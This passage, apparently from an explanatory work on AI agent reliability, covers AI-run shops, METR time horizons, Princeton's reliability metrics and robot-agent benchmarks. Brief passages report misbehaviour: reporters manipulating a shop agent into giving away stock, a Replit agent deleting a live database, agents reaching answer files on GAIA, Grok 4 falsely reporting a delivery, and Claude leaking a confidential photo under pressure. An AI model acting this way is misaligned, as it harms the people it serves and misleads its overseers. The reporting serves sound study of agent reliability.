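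Claudius faced a harder test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Claudius had become better at dealing with honest customers, but it still failed to keep to its goal of making a profit when people tried to undermine that goal.

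### The store that lost track of its own policy

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a much larger shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna set up the shop in time but failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend. It then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute.

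A later episode shows that an agent can fail to use information it still has in memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

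The policy was still in storage, since Luna could find it when told to look, but it had no effect because nothing prompted Luna to search for it. In a BDI agent, each late arrival would have been an event, and the interpreter would have automatically looked for a matching plan. Andon Labs could add something similar with a few lines of ordinary code that compare arrival times with the policy. But somebody would have to realise that this rule needed automatic checking, and Luna had presumably written other rules.

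One of the company's founders said a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Some people may approve of Luna waiting longer. The store had made no profit by August and was still losing money in September.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Each shop is only one example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more systematic measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent should complete half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs to do the task.

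METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes an average of their successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% horizon is $h$, because $P(t)$ is one half when $t = h$. The number $\beta$ determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $P(t)$ is 80%.

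That point is much lower. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours (its 50% horizon) and four times in five on tasks that take about 70 minutes (its 80% horizon). If the curve relating success rate to task length still holds at higher success rates, it would succeed nine times in ten on tasks of about 18 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to put much weight on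 that difference.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR reports that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project, so the horizon doesn't show that an agent could replace an experienced employee for a day and a half. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that software can score. Keeping a shop profitable for six months while customers ask for discounts is a different kind of problem, so a long horizon is better evidence of planning and problem-solving than of keeping to a goal.

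*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

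Independent analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

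METR revised the measure in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

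In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted. His criticism is strongest against people who extend the chart to whole jobs, which METR advises against. A coding agent can run tests to find its mistakes, whereas Luna could issue warnings for months without any signal that it had overlooked its own policy.

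## How consistently do these agents behave?

METR runs an agent six times on each task because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Rule-based controllers mostly don't have this problem. The sofa rules, for example, dim the lights whenever the same readings arrive in the same order. Mozer's ACHE varied its lighting, but only because Mozer designed it to experiment.

### Why a repeated request can have a different result

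These agents can act differently in the same situation, partly because software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the sofa readings make "asleep" 60% likely and "resting" 30% likely as the next word in the house agent's reasoning. On most evenings the agent would write that Ruth is asleep and dim the lights, but on some it would write that she is resting and perhaps leave them on.

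Developers can reduce this variation with a setting called the temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Some variation remains because computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the software picks.

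People also rarely phrase a request the same way twice, and the system changes when a company updates its model or a lamp manufacturer renames a field in its status reports. A renamed field would probably stop an older controller completely, so somebody would notice. A language-model agent usually interprets the new name correctly, which makes its occasional misreadings harder to spot.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a public example of inconsistent behavior. New York City's government launched a chatbot in 2024 to advise businesses, and ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers.

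### Eight successes in a row

An average success rate doesn't show this kind of variation. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt, and the next customer with the same problem should get the same result.

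If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{tasks}} \left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a single task, pass^$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Pass@2 is the share of pairs with at least one success, which here is 100%.

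Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2p_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Three invented agents, all with the same average, show how the measures differ:

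| How often the agent succeeds | Average | Eight successes in a row | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

If an agent succeeds at every task 90% of the time, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds at the other half 80% of the time, its average is still 90%, but the chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^8$, or about 58%. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks is the easiest to work with, because people can learn which tasks those are and do them themselves.

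Both measures are averages over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k doesn't show how reliability changes on individual tasks. A model update could raise a household agent's overall score but break a routine that a family uses every night. The paper therefore compares repeated runs task by task.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

People often estimate an agent's success rate on a task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its estimated success rate on a ten-step task is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. This estimate is correct only if the errors are independent and any wrong step ruins the task.

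In practice, steps often fail together. Suppose an agent doing a ten-step task identifies the right room in 95% of runs and gets every step right, but picks the wrong room in the other 5% and gets every step wrong. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. In the earlier trace, the heating system refused an override lasting until morning, so the agent tried a shorter one. If an agent notices and repairs four-fifths of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

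Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate how often an agent completes a whole task. A developer who tests each step separately, with accurate notes, would miss the errors caused by a false note, such as Claudius's record of its imaginary meeting. Multiplication did match o3-mini's results on smart-home instructions, but one match doesn't show that it works in general. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs as an open research question.

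Correlated errors also make backups less useful. If three agents each make mistakes independently 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers in those fields assess how often a system fails separately from how bad the failures are. For example, two agents may both complete 80% of their file-management tasks, but when they fail, one puts a file in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

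Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measure | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Whether they use similar amounts of time, money and computation |
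| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
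| | Brier score | How close its confidence is to the actual result, using squared errors |
| Safety | Compliance | How often it completes a task without breaking a rule |
| | Harm | How severe the violations are when they occur |

An agent can have perfect calibration but no discrimination. If it is 70% confident about every task and succeeds at 70% of them, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help identify the 30% it got wrong.

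### How the experiment worked

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually find manageable. To answer them, an agent may need to search the web, read files and write code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. The team used the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors.

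Each agent did every task five times. The temperature was zero for the models that allow users to set it, so only causes such as rounding could make their runs differ. Reasoning models don't allow this and ran on their default settings, so their runs may also differ because of random sampling.

The researchers then changed the conditions in several ways:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. One question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower ended "latest census pls".
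- **Faults:** Software interrupted 20% of tool calls with problems such as timeouts, server errors and lost connections.
- **Formats:** Tools returned the same information in a different form. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for rule violations and judged how severe the errors were.

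The fault test seems to have been fairly mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries an interrupted call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The first retry has a 30% chance of success, the second 50% and the third 70%. If the software ran this way, only about 2% of all calls ended in an error.

### Accuracy rose much more than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over about 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools may make consistent behaviour easier.

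Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. In November 2026 it still covered 15 agents. The table compares the least accurate agent with the most accurate.

| Score | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.80 | 0.85 |
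| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination alone | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Safety, reported separately | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. This supports the Dignums' warning that past success gives little assurance about the next attempt. Agents tended to choose similar types of action but varied their order, which can matter if something interrupts a run. If an agent stops after charging a customer's card but before checking the stock, the customer may have paid for something the shop doesn't have. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

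**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. The fault test was mild, which may partly explain why typos were harder for agents than a failing server.

**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not reliably improve. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

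**Safety.** Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

### Why safety is outside the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because a good average can hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, but it could have scored well on the other three measures.

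The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracting the result from one. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the 2024 model broke a rule in about 64% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.7, which gives a safety score of 0.55. Because the score is an average, an agent that did something catastrophic once in a thousand tasks, and otherwise broke no rules, would score 0.999. Anyone choosing an agent for work that could cause serious harm should therefore look at the worst failures individually.

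### Does the score measure what people want?

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but scored 0.76 for consistency, largely because it kept failing the same ones. As a model improves, it begins to complete many tasks some of the time before it can complete them every time, so its consistency may fall even as it becomes more useful. This accounts for some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

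The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it can rise when only accuracy has improved. On the dashboard it equals the Brier score for every agent. Suppose an agent always says it is 90% confident. Its Brier score is 0.35 if it succeeds at 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds at 80%, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Predictability accounts for nearly four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most accurate agents. Some of the small improvement in reliability may therefore just reflect the improvement in accuracy, which somewhat strengthens the researchers' main conclusion.

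A public review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, raises related objections. Equal weights may not suit any particular use; a bank, for example, cares more about harm than about how long each run takes. If some of the measures rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same quality more than once. The review also questions using one AI model to judge how severe another's mistakes are. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *New Paper* that the choice of measures is partly subjective, but they made it before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it.

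A mistake in the preprint's formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as a near-even split. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses the formula above. With only five runs, the corrected formula gives slightly high scores. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

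### Errors in the benchmarks

A reliable agent may look unreliable if a benchmark's answers are wrong. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy and predictability were better on the sound tasks, because a wrong answer key counts a correct solution as a failure and makes a confident agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so errors in τ-bench don't explain the low consistency. Later versions of the benchmark include corrections, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages.

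On GAIA, the team discovered that agents could open a file containing the correct answer and that some went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The team blocked both for the final version. τ-bench has only 26 valid tasks, so five runs of each give a small sample of 130 attempts per agent.

### Different routes to a good result

Two of the twelve measures lower an agent's score for doing a task differently each time, even if it always succeeds. That seems wrong for many uses. It doesn't matter whether the house agent checks the sofa or the guest list first, and a writing assistant that always suggested the same story would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out these measures where variety is helpful.

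There is some evidence that agents are wrong more often when they take different steps each time they repeat a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as retrieving data or scheduling. When a model used much the same tools in much the same order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied a lot. Variation in the values it passed to the tools had no clear relationship with success.

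This doesn't show that varied routes cause failures, because a difficult or ambiguous task may lead a model to try several routes, while an easy one may have a single obvious route. A developer can still use the pattern, since comparing the tools used across runs doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the house agent handles the same evening in five different ways, its designer should probably look into why.

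### Newer models

The dashboard doesn't yet include the strongest models of autumn 2026. Two of the models added in its latest update, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Results on other tests are more mixed.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that a stronger model mainly made agents more reliable, contrary to the idea that reliability lags behind capability. It tested agents that diagnose the causes of software failures, running each three times. When a stronger model replaced a weaker one, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved on some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With the weaker model, one agent's accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% between runs, so a comparison based on a single run could easily have ranked the wrong agent first.

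*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar projects, tested each model five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra got full marks all five times on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore suits a developer who can run several attempts and test them, while Astra might suit someone who needs the first attempt to work. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks but the most stable overall score, because its good and bad runs averaged out.

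*ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to work out a circuit's design by experimenting on its pins, and it found that the same two models were still far from dependable. Without guidance about the circuit's function, Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks (27.8%) on both of two runs, and Opus 5.5 passed 6 (33.3%). With guidance, Astra passed 7 (38.9%), a gain of only two tasks, and Opus 5.5 still passed 6.

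These tests use different tasks and measures, so they don't settle whether reliability is catching up. They do show that the newest models can still succeed at a difficult task on one run and fail it on the next.

### What three household agents would need

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that help a person who checks their work and agents that act alone. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that accuracy. The figures below roughly illustrate what different household jobs would require.

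A heating controller that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 a year. If 99% are right, the house will be too warm or too cold for about 88 hours a year. Most households would tolerate this if the hours were scattered and somebody could adjust the temperature. If the errors are correlated, those hours could be consecutive, leaving someone at home without heating for three and a half days in January. The controller therefore needs both about 99% accuracy and an ordinary thermostat that keeps the temperature within fixed limits whatever the model does.

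An email assistant that only writes drafts can be useful at 90% accuracy if its owner reads them before sending. It would be more useful if it could flag the drafts likely to be wrong, but agents' scores for this ability, called discrimination, are among the lowest of the twelve measures. If the assistant sends 30 messages a day by itself, 99% accuracy means a bad message about every three days, and 99.9% means about one a month. One a month may be acceptable if the mistake is a clumsy sentence, but not if a confidential file goes to the wrong person. The owner could let the assistant confirm appointments by itself but require approval for messages with attachments or new recipients.

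A medication reminder has to work every time. Two reminders a day make 730 a year, so at 99% accuracy about seven would go wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of a full year without a mistake is about 48% at 99.9% accuracy and about 93% at 99.99%. A repeated reminder could be as dangerous as a missed one if the person takes a second dose.

It would also be hard to show that an agent had reached this level. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand times, a tester would need about 3,000 representative trials with no failures. It would be safer to have an ordinary timer issue the reminders, as Botti's view of these agents would suggest, and to use the language model to answer questions about them. The model could also turn a prescription into a schedule, but a pharmacist or relative should check the schedule before the timer uses it.

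## What changes when the agent moves things in the physical world?

The household agents considered so far send messages and change settings, and a person can usually correct a wrong setting. A robot that brings Ruth a blanket has to cross a dim room and open its gripper next to someone asleep. If it fails, it may simply return without the blanket, or it may knock a glass off the table.

Physical surroundings impose limits that a database doesn't. The robot's cameras show only one side of the sofa, and a folded blanket can hide a pair of spectacles. The room also keeps changing while the model generates text. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre in the two seconds it might spend reasoning, and Ruth may wake and put her foot on a patch of floor that was clear a moment earlier. If the robot breaks a glass, a developer can't restore it from a backup like a deleted file. Motors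 and gripper pads also wear out, so a developer can't repeat a task 100,000 times as easily as in software, and a worn gripper holds things less firmly than the one used in training.

### Reflexes and plans in older robots

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a robot's control program into sensing, planning and acting. Sensors supplied a model of the world, a classical planner produced a plan from it, and a third program carried the plan out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two problems with this design. The world could change before the planner finished, and if one step went wrong, the robot carried out the remaining steps anyway. Gat calls the second problem "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

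Rodney Brooks proposed a different structure in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), building the control program in layers of increasing competence. He listed eight levels. The lowest avoids contact with objects, the next wanders around, the third explores, and the highest reasons about how objects behave. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layers keep running, so the robot should still avoid objects if the map-making layer fails.

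These robots moved quickly around laboratories while the older kind were still computing their plans, but they did less well on longer tasks. One of them, Herbert, fetched drink cans in an office, but Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task without a mistake. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change near the bottom could force engineers to redesign everything above it. The robots also stored very little information. Sonar sometimes bounces off a wall at an angle and never returns, so a robot that hasn't kept its reading from a second earlier may drive into the wall.

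Around 1990, at least three groups independently arrived at a design with three parts, which run at the same time:

- The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. It stores almost nothing, and each cycle must finish within a short, fixed time.
- The sequencer chooses which loop should run next, using a record of what has happened so far.
- The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning. The robot may switch behaviours several times before the deliberator produces an answer.

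Gat, who designed one of these systems, also wanted the controller to detect its own failures, since no real robot avoids them all. If the gripper closes on nothing, the controller should report this so that the sequencer can try again.

### SayCan: useful and possible

A language model can suggest plans for tasks that nobody programmed, but a model trained on text has no information about what a particular robot can do at a particular moment. Asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a house that doesn't have one. This is a practical form of the grounding objection. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that addressed this problem by combining two estimates.

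SayCan starts with a fixed list of skills that the robot has learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model doesn't write a plan freely. Instead, the software reads off how probable the model finds each description as the next step. A separate neural network looks at the camera image and estimates whether the skill would work now. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts can serve as a probability of success. The score for each skill is

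$$\text{score} = P(\text{useful} \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

Suppose that the host spills a drink and the sponge is out of sight. With invented numbers:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge as twice as useful as finding one, but the robot goes to find one first because it is less likely to succeed at picking up a sponge it can't see. It then adds that step to the text and calculates all the scores again. With a sponge in front of the camera, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would then get the highest score. The robot repeats this until "done" scores highest.

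The formula has no term for the damage a failure would do. A sponge and a full teapot would get the same score if they were equally useful and equally easy to lift. A designer could subtract the expected damage, so that the score becomes $up - (1-p)c$, where $u$ is usefulness, $p$ the chance of success and $c$ the damage from a failure. With $u = 0.6$, $p = 0.8$ and $c = 3$, the score falls from 0.48 to −0.12 and the robot leaves the teapot alone. But somebody would have to set a damage value for every breakable object, much as Mozer had to put a price on discomfort.

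Ahn and colleagues gave 101 instructions in two kitchens to a one-armed robot using PaLM-540B, the language model also used in the ReAct experiments. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, the robot chose a correct sequence of actions for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 81% and carried out 60%. The robot's movements were noticeably less reliable in the unfamiliar room, although its plans were almost as good.

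Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the estimates and 18% without them. Overall, the estimates halved the planning failures. That describes the planning results more accurately than the statement in Ahn and colleagues' introduction that grounding nearly doubled performance.

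The language model in SayCan, Ahn and colleagues' robot system, caused 65% of the errors. On long tasks it often stopped early, for example after bringing one of two objects. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the robot planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because its movements failed. SayCan also added each chosen skill to its list of steps whether or not the skill had worked.

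### Models that output movements

SayCan could use only the skills on its list. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs the movements directly, so nobody has to list every skill in advance. Google DeepMind pairs such a model with a second one that reasons about the task. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its first report on this work, calls the second model's speciality embodied reasoning, which includes connecting words for objects and positions to the scene.

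In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's robotics team describes how the two models divide the work. The reasoning model treats the action model as a tool. If somebody asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The reasoning model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, and decides that the traveller needs a rain jacket.
2. It sends the action model an instruction: pack the rain jacket into the luggage.
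3. The action model breaks this into movements of a few seconds, beginning with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may write even smaller steps, such as closing the gripper.
4. It outputs the commands for the arms and hands.
5. The reasoning model watches the camera images, decides when the jacket is in the case and sends the next instruction.

The action model can also recover from some accidents by itself. When a water bottle slipped from a robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next reasoning step was to pick it up with the left hand.

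Testing on real robots is slow, so the team ran more than 90% of its development trials in simulation. For the published comparisons, the team used real robots and changed the lighting and background, the wording of the instructions, or the objects and their positions. The hardest test combined a new task with a new environment. The 1.5 model did better than its predecessors on every kind of change, though on two of the three robots it had also trained on more data. Robots could also do some tasks that appeared only in the training data from a different type of robot.

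Longer jobs depended heavily on the reasoning model. The team chose eight, such as sorting rubbish and checking food for a nut allergy, some of which required a web search. The action model alone reached at most 44% on a score that gives credit for partial progress, while the pair often came close to 80%. The team also replaced the specialised reasoning model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general one, and compared the causes of failure:

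| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash in charge | Specialised reasoning model in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Even with the better model in charge, more than half of the failures came from planning or from misjudging when a step was finished.

Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it can control a whole humanoid, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rates from Google DeepMind's own tests. The humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one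 in only 36% of the time, perhaps because it first had to line up the thread. It sealed a ziplock bag, which Parada lists among the robot's new abilities, in 40% of attempts.

The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. If the success rate on the light bulb task doubled, it would still be only 72%. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoids running the new model took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order required for the assembly line, succeeding 96% of the time.

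The company hasn't said how many trials that figure covers. If it applies to single parts, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong. A factory uses the same containers and parts every day. Google DeepMind now uses another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn camera recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated practice runs. Practicing on a copy of the real scene is a sensible way to prepare a robot for a production line, but it makes the factory result weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a living room it has never entered.

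### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, the company behind Claudius's shop, tested the reasoning half of such a system on a robot without hands. The robot was small and wheeled, built on a robot vacuum base, with a camera and a laser scanner for mapping. A language model ran in a ReAct-style loop and called tools to drive, turn, take photographs, view the map and send messages. The task was to deliver butter to someone in another room.

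Each model attempted six tasks five times. Three people who didn't know the building drove the same robot through a web page.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
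| Cross the building in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The people averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Each model made 30 attempts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.1 by only one attempt.

The 60% score for crossing the building overstates the model's ability. Models tended to choose a point in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's successes mainly to luck, because failed attempts sometimes left the robot drifting round the right corner. In another task, Claude thought the correct bag was the likely one, turned to get a better view, lost sight of all the packages and gave up. The researchers scored this as a failure but point out that seeking more information is often better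 than guessing.

The failures involving people are more worrying for a household robot. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its dock six seconds later. No model detected that the recipient had gone. A robot with that weakness might carry a blanket to the sofa after Ruth has moved to her bedroom, then report it as delivered.

Some models drove the robot down stairs until the researchers wrote in the instructions that it had wheels. Even then, a model that approached the stairs to photograph them as a warning could misjudge the distance and drive the robot over the edge. The researchers also told models that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to repair the charger in return for a photograph of a confidential document. Claude sent the photograph, though it may not have recognised that the document was confidential.

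Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the specialised reasoning model, scored only 27%, below the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that training a model to point at objects and judge distances doesn't teach it to wait for a person. The result is consistent with Google DeepMind's own comparison, which used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

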